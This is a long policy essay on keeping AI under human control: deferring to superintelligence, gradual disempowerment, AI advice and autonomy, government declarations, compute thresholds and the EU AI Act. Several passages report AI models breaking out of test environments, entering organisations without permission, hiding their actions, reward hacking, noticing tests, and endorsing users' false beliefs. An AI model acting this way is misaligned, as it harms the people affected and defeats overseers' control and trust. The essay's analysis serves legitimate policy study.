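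A good record is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If a system makes 100 decisions without a serious mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 3%, since a system with that rate would have about a 5% chance of such a record (0.97¹⁰⁰). A 3% error rate may be acceptable for parking fines, but not for decisions that could start a war. A good record on decisions that people can check is also weak evidence about the ones they can't.

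The main argument for deferring anyway is that it might save lives. The World Health Organization estimates that the Covid-19 pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. If a superintelligent authority could have halved that number, refusing to obey it would have led to about 7.5 million more deaths. Most of those who died had little influence over their own governments' pandemic policies to begin with. People could also consent to the authority in a referendum and vote every five years on whether to keep it. People can exercise autonomy by deciding to follow someone else's judgement, as when they hire a lawyer or join a monastery.

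One reply is that knowing best does not give anyone the right to command. The philosopher David Estlund calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor who knows that a patient should stop smoking may not lock him up. This reply is convincing when a person risks only his own life, but less so when millions of other people might die.

A better reply is that people might lose the ability to withdraw their consent. After 20 years, the epidemiologists who could have done the authority's job would have retired, and few people would have trained to replace them. Voters would have to rely on the authority's own account of how well it had done. They would still have the right to dismiss it, but few people would be able to take over its work. Many of the people living under it would never have voted to create it.

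It would help keep the authority dismissible if human officials did its work for one month a year, which would maintain their skills and show how much difference the authority made. But if it saved 3.75 million lives a year, about 300,000 more people would die during a month without it. The better the authority was, the harder these breaks would be to justify. This is a good reason to start with fields where a month of human decisions would do little harm, and to keep the system as an adviser where possible. Rost also suggests limiting any such authority to matters where people can judge the results.

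### Losing control without handing it over

People might never get to vote on the question. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future through many sensible decisions to use AI. No machine would have to rebel, and no small group of people would have to seize power. It could happen in five steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today. Voting and shopping are part of the reason, but these systems also depend on people's work and cooperation.
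2. AI does more of that work better and more cheaply. Companies that insist on human supervision lose business to those that don't, and governments fear falling behind other countries.
3. Profits, tax revenue and military strength come increasingly from machines, so companies and governments lose less by ignoring people.
4. Losses in one area spread to others. Companies spend their AI profits on lobbying and advertising, for example, and people who might have resisted get more of their news and advice from AI.
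5. People have too little influence left to reverse the process. They might live comfortably for a while, but AI companies could eventually outbid them for land and energy.

A government that relies less on its people's taxes loses less money by mistreating them. Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, including $80 billion from taxes on its people's wages and spending. If it treats them so badly that a tenth of them emigrate or stop working, it loses about $8 billion. If AI companies instead paid $90 billion and ordinary people paid $10 billion, the same mistreatment would cost the government only about $1 billion.

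Much of the evidence is historical. Like Trammell and Ho, Kulveit and colleagues trace political rights partly to the need for educated workers, and they add governments' need for willing soldiers. They also cite "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to depend less on their citizens. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, which shows that good institutions can survive a windfall. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil in 1969, and its people still work and pay taxes, so its example doesn't show that such institutions could survive full automation.

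It is also unclear whether the process has begun. Workers' share of American national income has stayed near 60% for over a century, by the figures Kulveit and colleagues use, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. The paper's proposed measures of human influence would be more useful than these totals because they would count AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, and track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make.

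Kulveit and colleagues think replacing wages with public payments would make one part of the problem worse, because the government would gain power over the people who live on those payments. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing all this.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that nearly every effect in the story reinforces the others, while the people losing power hardly fight back. He thinks they would organise, protest and elect different politicians, and that some countries would adopt AI much more slowly than others. The most disruptive period might come before AI was very powerful, because people would react to what they expected it to do. In the same way, a bank can fail because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money.

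Jedlička gives a reason to expect people to resist, which is a good criticism of the claim that they would drift quietly into powerlessness. But resistance works best while employers and governments still need the people resisting, and strikes lose their force once machines do most of the work. Jedlička gives no reason to expect that people would succeed if they started late.

### Personal autonomy and AI advice

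A person could keep every political right and still let a chatbot decide whom they marry. Personal autonomy therefore needs its own protection, in addition to protections for collective self-government. Using AI does not automatically harm personal autonomy. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she uses GPS loses a skill but can still go where she wants.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) use that example to distinguish losing a skill from losing control of one's life. The researchers, from Anthropic and other organisations, used a tool designed to protect users' privacy. With it, they searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could give people false beliefs, replace their moral judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. In the worst cases, Claude endorsed users' beliefs that someone was persecuting them, or wrote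 dozens of romantic messages for people who seemed to send them unchanged. Some people later expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common serious problem, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day, one in a thousand would be 100,000. The researchers usually could not see what people did afterwards, so most of these conversations may have done no harm. More worryingly, users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. A company that trains its models to please users could unintentionally make the problem worse.

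It is harder to establish whether the advice changes what people do. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 572 people in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Some acted as advisers, while the others decided how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity if they won. Of those deciding, some first discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

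| | ChatGPT | Human adviser | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which the adviser affirmed the person's choice | 87% | 47% | – |
| Average amount suggested, when the adviser named one | £36.70 | £35.90 | – |
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |

People rated ChatGPT as more trustworthy and more convincing than the human advisers, but the differences in donations were small enough to be due to chance. This is only weak evidence that ChatGPT had no effect. Its users gave £4.60 less than people who had no advice, which would be a 15% fall in giving if the difference were real. The conversations lasted only about four minutes, and people may behave differently after consulting the same assistant for years.

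When the researchers asked ChatGPT directly how to split the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation it suggested much less, apparently because it adapted to the person it was advising. This adaptation is reassuring for people who fear that AI will impose its own values, but less so for people who want an adviser to tell them when they are wrong.

An assistant designed to persuade might be different. Maier and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which advice encouraging dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether it came from a person or an AI. So it matters who can instruct the assistant. Suppose the payroll clerk in Nairobi asks an assistant whether to accept a redundancy payment, and the company that makes the assistant also sells the software replacing her. She can't see whether the company has told the assistant to discourage disputes.

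Some of Rost's conditions work well at this scale. She should be able to see whose instructions the assistant follows, correct it, and move her records to a competitor if she stops trusting it. A lawyer who secretly worked for the employer would lose his licence, and the law could impose a similar duty on companies that sell personal assistants. These protections would leave her free to question the assistant's advice, though they would not make her do so.

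### What governments have promised

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a declaration that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". It received 22 signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, though Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) says 22 countries adopted it. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by the next day (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

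The leaders called on companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and on governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could verify compliance and call governments together when AI crossed certain thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the declaration is not binding and sets no thresholds. The declaration also does not say which decisions must stay with people or what counts as control.

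Critics wanted governments to use the powers they already have. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* quotes Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, as saying that politicians were losing control of the companies, not the technology. He called for enforcing existing European law and American laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' concern but wanted every country to license AI companies and shut unsafe ones out of its market.

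France hosted a follow-up on 9 November. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), participants promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. The framework could help inspectors find a dangerous model, but it would not settle how much power a safe model should have.

The United States and China have a narrower understanding about war, but VOA reports that it appears in no written statement from their November meeting. It is known mainly from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described it on television on 20 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that they should be involved in launching any "major military operation". The second version would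 allow AI to start small operations alone. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi said that AI must always remain under human control but did not mention military decisions.

The United States and China have been clearer before. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put this in writing, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

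Even a written promise to keep humans involved could give them little control. Suppose ten officers, each working eight hours a day, review the targets that an AI system recommends. At 600 targets a day, each officer has eight minutes per target. At 6,000, each has 48 seconds, and an officer who rejects a recommendation may have to explain why they ignored a system that is usually right. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines unless governments defined which decisions must stay with people. A useful agreement would need to set a minimum review time or a maximum number of decisions per officer, and give each side a way to check that the other complies.

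The declaration and the military understanding say little about the slower loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A government could still claim to have kept its promises if it required an officer's approval for every missile while software gradually took over its tax office, police and courts.

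## Writing rules for a technology that does not exist yet

To turn a promise of human control into law, lawmakers have to be precise about a machine that nobody has built. Rules written now might govern the wrong thing, but waiting until somebody builds the machine might leave it too late to regulate.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The social control of technology*, the British technology policy scholar David Collingridge (1980) described a "dilemma of control". "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, in a passage quoted by the Technology Liberation Front (2018), but once the need is obvious, change is "expensive, difficult and time-consuming". His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. By the early 1950s, when a chemist traced much of Los Angeles's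 smog to exhaust fumes, the city had grown up around the car.

Collingridge blamed this rigidity on entrenched interests, competition, long lead times and large scale. AI already has all four. Companies compete with one another, data centres take years to plan and build, and many firms have reorganised their work around the models.

He advised people to make decisions they could later reverse or correct, and did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. This advice favours caution about building superintelligence, because a government can end a pause next year but nobody could recall a system that had escaped human control. The advice is less clear for a pause lasting decades, since people could die waiting for better medicine and those deaths could not be reversed.

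The dilemma is worse for some technologies than others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, in the *UCLA Law Review*, finds that governments manage risks better when they can build precautions into equipment and official routines, or when the danger comes from research rather than products in use. They do worse with capabilities that are vague and widely spread. Once on sale, superintelligence would be spread very widely, but a few companies would train it first, on expensive machines that inspectors can find. Rules about chips and training are therefore more likely to work than rules about everything people might do with the finished system.

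### Three definitions

A rule about superintelligence needs a definition, and the ones now in use cover very different things.

The White House has the broadest definition of superintelligence. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* reports that, for now, the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. The U.S. Code defines artificial intelligence as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals people have given it, which includes spam filters and satnavs.

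The order changes no statute and places no duties on companies, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). But it gave the president's science adviser until late November to propose a new legal definition. If Congress adopted one, laws that now refer to artificial intelligence could cover more products or fewer. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies still use the old term.

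Confusion over the word "superintelligence" matters outside government offices too. Trump told the UN General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence," as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He was expressing support for the AI industry in general, but the bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar uses the same word for a technology whose development it would make a crime.

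That bill, as introduced, covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The difficulty is deciding which humans to compare it with. Suppose a model is tested in 100 intellectual fields and beats the average adult in 90, the average professional in 60 and the best specialist in 15. The bill would ban it under the first two comparisons but not the third. Today's strongest models would probably also be banned under some comparisons and not others. American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what they forbid, so a ban with long prison sentences would need to specify the comparison group.

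The sponsors' summary from early September covered systems that "match or exceed" people, a definition that would have been easier to apply to current models. Sanders and Casar also included systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level, so a developer might have been liable for what a customer could turn its model into.

The bill's other test is whether a system could destroy or disempower humanity. This is closer to what people fear, but nobody can test it directly. Inspectors could check for component abilities, such as breaking into computers or hiding from monitors, and a court would have to decide how many of these a system must have to count as a superintelligence.

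OpenAI's definition of superintelligence requires a system to outperform the smartest people even when they have AI to help them. Almost nothing meets it today. A chess engine would meet it at chess, because engines are now so good that a human partner adds almost nothing, whereas in the late 1990s a strong player with a computer could beat a computer playing alone. No system meets the definition across most fields, because scientists and engineers still improve on what AI does alone.

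This definition is a sensible description of a distant goal, but it would be a poor trigger for a safety rule. By the time a system met it, the smartest people with the best tools could no longer add anything to the system's work, and they would probably have trouble supervising it.

### How long a compute threshold lasts

A compute threshold avoids these arguments, but it becomes outdated as researchers get better performance from the same amount of computation. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation a language model needs to reach a given level of performance had been falling about threefold a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated the gain at about sixfold a year.

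Suppose a law sets its limit at 10²⁶ FLOP, and a company has just trained a model with 4 × 10²⁶. If methods improve by a factor of r each year, then after t years another company could match that model with:

4 × 10²⁶ ÷ rᵗ

| Years later | Computation needed if methods improve threefold a year | If they improve sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 6.7 × 10²⁵ |
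| 2 | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁴ |

The matching model falls below the limit after about 15 months at the slower rate and nine months at the faster one. Lowering the limit tenfold, to 10²⁵, would delay this by another 25 and 15 months, respectively.

These rates are averages over benchmark scores, and the computation needed for a particular dangerous ability might fall more slowly or more quickly. Defenders of thresholds can also say that the limit only has to catch the leading models, which usually use the most computation. That defence became weaker on 4 December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He added that outsiders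 had usually overestimated the training computation.

His colleague Sam McCandlish said a rule that relied only on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs would miss some highly capable models, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's AI safety law. Since June it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish thinks the lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because it trains more efficiently. He is conceding a disadvantage for Anthropic, but the claim about efficiency also flatters the newly listed company.

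The disclosure is awkward for Plan A, which relies on inspectors watching every set of chips large enough to use its published methods dangerously. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, asks whether that assumption still holds. The secret Chinese site in the scenario has the equivalent of 500,000 H100 chips. If each does 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and is busy 40% of the time, the site would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in:

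10²⁶ ÷ (500,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 505,000 seconds, or about six days

This makes the site look more dangerous than it is. A final training run comes after many smaller experiments, and Epoch AI has estimated that experiments took most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. A secret project that read the published results could skip some of these experiments, but not all. Another LessWrong user replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶, since Kaplan's statement covers most models, not all. He also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" in AI research. Limits on a company's total chips may therefore last longer than limits on a single training run.

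Someone also needs the power to change the threshold. A 2025 Senate bill set it at 10²⁶ and let the energy secretary write an alternative definition, subject to approval by Congress, according to Congress Docket. The Sanders and Casar bill leaves the threshold to the head of the new department. A threshold could become outdated before Congress approved a change. The department head could act in time, but one appointed by a president who wanted faster progress could raise the threshold instead of lowering it.

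### Measuring the model instead

OpenAI's answer is to limit perplexity. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, called loss, and lower is better for both. Companies measure loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well.

Kaplan's main objection is that reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable while leaving its pretraining loss unchanged. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks.

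| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. It could also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which might make their models less safe. When the rewards are badly designed, a model can learn to get a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Anthropic's larger models scored better in the company's own tests of whether they behave as intended, though Kaplan warns that larger models are also better at noticing when someone is testing them.

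He proposes combining several measures, including benchmarks on the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and records of how much AI is speeding up research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies. A company is less likely to cheat on five measures than on one, but a law would have to specify what happens when the measures conflict. Regulators could act when any one measure crossed its threshold, and accept more false alarms.

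### Does European law cover a model before release?

Several of the incidents that alarmed legislators in 2026 happened while companies were testing their models. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and that Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from the systems of outside evaluators and got into three organisations without permission. A Meta model hacked another company after someone misconfigured a test. A law that applies only to products on sale could miss all of these incidents.

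Lawyers disagree about whether the European Union's AI Act has that gap. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Legislators wanted to protect ordinary research, but on a plain reading the exemption also covers an AI company's safety tests, even when they go badly.

Other parts of the Act suggest the opposite. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as its sale or use. The duty to notify the European Commission can begin once a company knows that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, which may be before training ends. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission treated a model's life as starting with its main pretraining run. On this view, developers have duties during training that the exemption cannot remove.

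The exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions", a phrase the Act uses for deliberate trials outside a laboratory. The Hugging Face break-in affected the real world, but nobody intended OpenAI's agents to leave the laboratory. No court has decided whether the break-in counts as such testing.

The gap would matter most for a model that a company never sold. A developer could keep its best system in-house and use it to design the next one, which is how an intelligence explosion would begin. The Act's preamble exempts some purely internal uses. Legislators could close the gap by applying the duties to any model above the threshold from the start of training, even if the developer did not plan to release it. Universities would be largely unaffected, since few can afford a training run of that size.

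### Promises made in advance

Companies could fill such gaps with their own promises. Anthropic made the best-known one in September 2023, when its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. A 2024 revision added that Anthropic might lower its standards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

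The argument is serious, but it was just as strong in 2023. The difference is that by 2026 Anthropic might actually have to pause, at great cost. A promise to stop is easy to make while the danger is remote, so the real test comes when the company has the most reason to break it.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, though safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one, and that the company decides for itself what counts as safety research. Anthropic also reported the delay in its stock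 market listing documents, where a false statement carries legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did delay something.

Amodei thinks voluntary steps spread. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over, and says those companies then take more interest in the practices. thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence also pushes its rivals to race. Competition for staff may well spread practices that are easy to adopt, but it is less likely to spread a willingness to stop for a year. Amodei's request to Congress suggests that he agrees.

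### Rules that can change

A law could be written in advance and take effect only when a measurement showed that it was needed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers candidates: how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee the AI agents that do it, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

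Suppose a law required outside inspectors once the share reached 10%. At that rate of growth, the share would go from 10% to 26% in less than two months, so officials who checked every three months could miss the entire rise. Governments that tie income support to unemployment have more time to notice a change and can correct a late start with back payments. A trigger for AI research would need continuous reporting by someone other than the company and a threshold low enough to allow for delay.

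Expiry dates force legislators to reconsider a rule that may have been wrong, but the result depends on what happens if they do nothing. The United States banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years in 1994, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. The Patriot Act of 2001 gave the government new powers to collect business records, due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept renewing them until 2020. A surveillance power should therefore lapse unless legislators vote to keep it, preferably after an independent report on how officials have used it. A ban on superintelligence should not lapse so easily, because a deadlocked legislature might then allow something that nobody could reverse.

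Review dates without automatic expiry are safer but easier to ignore, and the reviews are often years apart. The EU is due to evaluate its AI Act in 2029 and then every four years. If methods improved sixfold a year, the computation needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of almost 1,300 between two evaluations. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold sooner, but legislators would reconsider the Act's larger assumptions, such as its exemption for testing, during the evaluations.

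Governments can also set up an institution provisionally, as they did with Intelsat. This suits AI, because countries that disagree about the final arrangement might accept a temporary one. But temporary arrangements can last. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. A provisional AI agency could also be too weak to do its job, since a company that expected it to close in three years might wait. And if superintelligence arrived while the temporary rules were in force, whoever held power under them might never have to renegotiate.

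Another remedy is to test a policy before it is adopted, by writing a detailed story of what would happen under it. The AI Futures Project did this with Plan A. The method is useful because the writer has to decide who acts, in what order and with what information, which are details a list of principles can leave out.

Suppose the House version of the Sanders and Casar bill becomes law in January 2027, and work on models above 10²⁵ FLOP stops at once. In March, a researcher finds that a model already on sale will help people make a virus, but the pause forbids retraining it. Meanwhile, other companies train models with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold. By January 2028, if training methods have become six times as efficient, those models match ones that would have taken more than 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year earlier. The head of the new department could lower the threshold, but the Senate has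 not yet confirmed anybody for the post. The bill therefore needs an exception for safety repairs, and an acting official needs the power to change the threshold.

Such a story is not a forecast. If it has 15 steps and each is 90% likely given the ones before, the chance that all of them happen is only about 21%. A policy that fails in one believable story needs repair, but one that succeeds may do so only because the writer chose events that favor it. In the AI 2040 scenario, for instance, the United States makes only good choices. It would help to have opponents of a policy write the story, or to run war games in which other people play the governments and companies.

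### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that governments should plan for superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat inventing a method, building products with it and getting organisations to use them as separate steps, each with its own pace. Factories needed about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and working practices. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, banks and governments to be at least as slow with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish intelligence from power. In their view, a clever system can do only what people give it access to do, so auditing,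 monitoring and ordinary computer security can keep it under control even if nobody fully solves the problem of giving it the right goals.

From this they conclude that governments should build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Their example is phishing, in which criminals use emails to trick people into giving away passwords. When a criminal asks a model to write a polite email from a bank, the request often looks the same as a legitimate one. But email filters and secure logins can stop the attack whoever wrote the message. Other measures include reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and using AI to find security flaws before attackers do.

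They are sceptical of policies that restrict who may build powerful models, because such limits are hard to enforce, concentrate power in the few companies that remain, and leave everyone badly prepared if one model leaks. The great advantage of resilience under Collingridge's dilemma is that it is useful whether or not superintelligence is coming, so a government doesn't have to guess right.

The strongest reply is that slow adoption elsewhere doesn't slow an AI company's own research. A hospital may take ten years to trust a new system, but Anthropic could give Claude a quarter of its research work within six months. Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI 2040 scenario, adds that people began relying on AI for medical and legal questions before it had proved itself. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that research has bottlenecks too, such as computing power and the time experiments take,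 and that a better model still needs access to the world before it can do much.

The escapes of 2026 give each side some support. Meta's model escaped because of a misconfigured test, the sort of mistake that ordinary security practice exists to prevent. But OpenAI's agents also hid what they were doing, and security that depends on spotting misbehaviour becomes less effective as systems get better at concealing it. Resilience also depends on someone being left to recover. It is the right approach to phishing and probably to most misuse, but offers little protection if a single failure could be final.

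In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of points on which they and the AI Futures Project agree. Both groups expect AI to remain a normal technology until someone builds and deploys a system that can do every intellectual task people can. They agree that the world would stop being normal if that happened soon, though Narayanan and Kapoor still thought it unlikely. Both want companies to be more open, with outside audits and incident reports, and want governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

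The two groups remain divided over measures that would be serious mistakes if superintelligence never came, such as limits on training. Narayanan and Kapoor want better evidence before adopting them. Much of that evidence would come from inside the companies, while their models were taking over research and before anything went on sale. The reporting rules that both groups favour would therefore have to apply during that stage, which the AI Act may exempt.
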